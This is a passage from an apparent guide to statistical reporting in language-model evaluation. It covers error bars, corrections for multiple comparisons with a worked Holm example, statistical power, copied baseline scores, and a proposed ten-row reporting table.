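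A figure such as "80.9 ± 1.2" also needs a label explaining what the 1.2 is. If three runs have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the standard error of their average is 0.7, and the 95% interval extends 3.0 points either side, because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. Papers put any of these three numbers after the "±". Under the checklist for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, reproduced in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), authors should state which one they are showing and which source of variation it covers.

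### Many comparisons

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no real difference. Four equally good models make six pairs to compare, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be 26% if the tests were independent. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated this case and found 19%. The rate is lower because the pairs share models, but it is still almost four times the 5% a reader would expect.

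The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Suppose a team compares four prompts with a baseline and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.014, 0.030 and 0.200.

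1. Compare the smallest, 0.004, with 0.05/4, or 0.0125. It passes.
2. Compare the next, 0.014, with 0.05/3, or about 0.0167. It passes.
3. Compare 0.030 with 0.05/2, or 0.025. It fails, so the procedure stops, and the last two prompts have no established effect.

Without correction, three prompts would have looked successful, and only one would have with the Bonferroni correction. *Beyond IID* (2026) points out that Holm's method also works when the tests are related. Tests usually are related when every method answers the same questions.

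Mandujano Reyes compared six models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. One of those three narrowly missed the significance threshold under another valid analysis. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), 28 of 48 comparisons remained significant after Holm's correction. The main finding held in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task before the correction and in 9 after it.

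The correction for multiple comparisons has to count every comparison the researchers made, including those left out of the paper. *evalci* (2026) describes software for this and applies it to a ranking of nine models. The table shows only the eight pairs of neighbouring models, but the correction covers all 36 pairs because a ranking implies an order for every pair. Three of the eight neighbouring pairs were indistinguishable.

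Holm's method may be too strict for a first search through many ideas. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which *Talent or Luck?* (2025) uses for its main analysis, instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. That is reasonable if a new experiment will check those results, but it gives weaker support for a claim that a particular self-improvement method works.

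Strict corrections for multiple comparisons can miss real differences. In simulations with right-or-wrong scores and between 15 and 1,000 questions, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that Holm's method had only a 22% chance of detecting a true best option. A team can avoid most of this loss of sensitivity by naming one main comparison before it sees the results and labelling the rest as exploratory.

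Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result, and no correction removes that inflation. Testing the winner on new questions gives an unbiased estimate.

### The smallest gain an experiment can detect

Before running an experiment, a team can calculate whether it has a reasonable chance of detecting the gain it hopes for. The usual standard is an 80% chance of a significant result, which requires a true gain of about 2.8 standard errors. In the example with 40 rescues and 25 regressions, that gain is 4.5 points.

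A true gain of 3 points would therefore give a significant result only about 46% of the time. The test would need about 1,130 questions instead of 500 to raise this to 80%, if answers changed at the same rate. Miller reaches a similar figure with different assumptions, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. Sampling more answers per question can also help. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling each model ten times per question instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

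Small experiments also overstate the gains they find. With a standard error of 1.6 points, only a measured gain above about 3.2 points counts as significant. If the true gain is 1.5 points, every significant result will overstate it by a factor of two or more. When journals and conferences favour significant results, the published gains will be too large even if every team is honest.

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two methods are equally good. The interval from −0.15 to 6.15 points includes zero, but also gains that many users would pay for. To claim equivalence, a team should decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, perhaps 1 point, and then show that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero.

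### Numbers copied from other papers

Many results tables mix new scores with scores from earlier papers. Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, checked this for methods that use language models to classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. In one section of a paper's main results table, all 32 baseline scores were identical to those in an earlier paper. The later paper states that it adopted the earlier one's settings, but Podstawski found no statement that the scores themselves were copied.

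Scores copied from another paper may not be comparable, because experiments on a method with the same name can differ. Two papers reported 94.2% and 81.8% for the same method on the same training and test split. Their settings may have differed, as far as the papers document them. Podstawski recommends marking copied scores, and copying them only when the data, inputs and tuning are the same. One of the two papers also gave no measure of variation, so nobody can test whether its lead was more than chance.

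Weak baselines are common outside language models too. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain physics equations faster than standard numerical methods. According to the review, 60 of them underreported how well the standard methods performed.

### A table that a paper could adopt

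A paper could put the following ten rows beside its main result. Most of the reasons for including them come from experiments in which the missing information changed the conclusion.

| Row | What to report | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Exact name, version and size; pretrained only or instruction-tuned | Random rewards added 16.7 points to one model's MATH-500 score and took 5.7 from another's |
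| Data and labels | Number and source of training examples, and every use of an answer key | Ordinary fine-tuning on the same solutions did about as well as ART |
| Starting score | The score, the prompt and set-up behind it, and the best score others have published | Published starting scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 span almost 28 points |
| Tokens spent | Tokens read and written per question, including those of any verifier | Bilal and colleagues' refinement made 13 times as many calls as the vote it beat |
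| Equal-cost baseline | The score of voting, or best-of-N for prose, at the same cost | In Mirzaei's 36 comparisons, no method reliably beat voting |
| Rescues and regressions | Both counts | The same net gain can be nearly certain or mostly noise |
| Interval | A paired 95% interval for the gain, and what it covers | Two separate scores give a much wider interval than the data support |
| Runs | Training runs per method and answers per question, with every score | A new seed alone moved Kirouane and Petrocheilos' score by 7.7 points |
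| Copied numbers | A mark on each score taken from another paper | Podstawski found scores for one method 12.5 points apart |
| Outputs | Every answer, with the scoring code | Lyu rescored the same answers, and a gain of 30.6 points fell to 9.8 |

Most of these rows take almost no effort to fill in, since any team that ran the experiment already has the information. Releasing both systems' outputs is the most valuable of the easy ones. It lets anyone count the rescues and regressions, calculate the interval, estimate the tokens written and check the scoring, none of which is possible from two percentages alone.

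A team should check the starting score before paying for more experiments, because an error in it can be larger than the whole gain. Comparing it with the score reported by the model's developer takes minutes. If the team's score is several points lower, the team should first look for cut-off answers and format mismatches.

For a prompted method, the remaining computation should go to the equal-compute baseline. Sampling 16 answers per question once helps with two rows, because it gives the voting curve and shows how much the base model's score varies between samples.

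When a method involves training, repeating runs of the main method and its strongest competitor is more useful than testing more variants. Kirouane and Petrocheilos built five more sets of training data to fix what looked like a data problem before they repeated a run and found that the differences were within the noise. A team that can run each method only once can still report that one trained model beats another, as long as it doesn't present this as a ranking of the methods.
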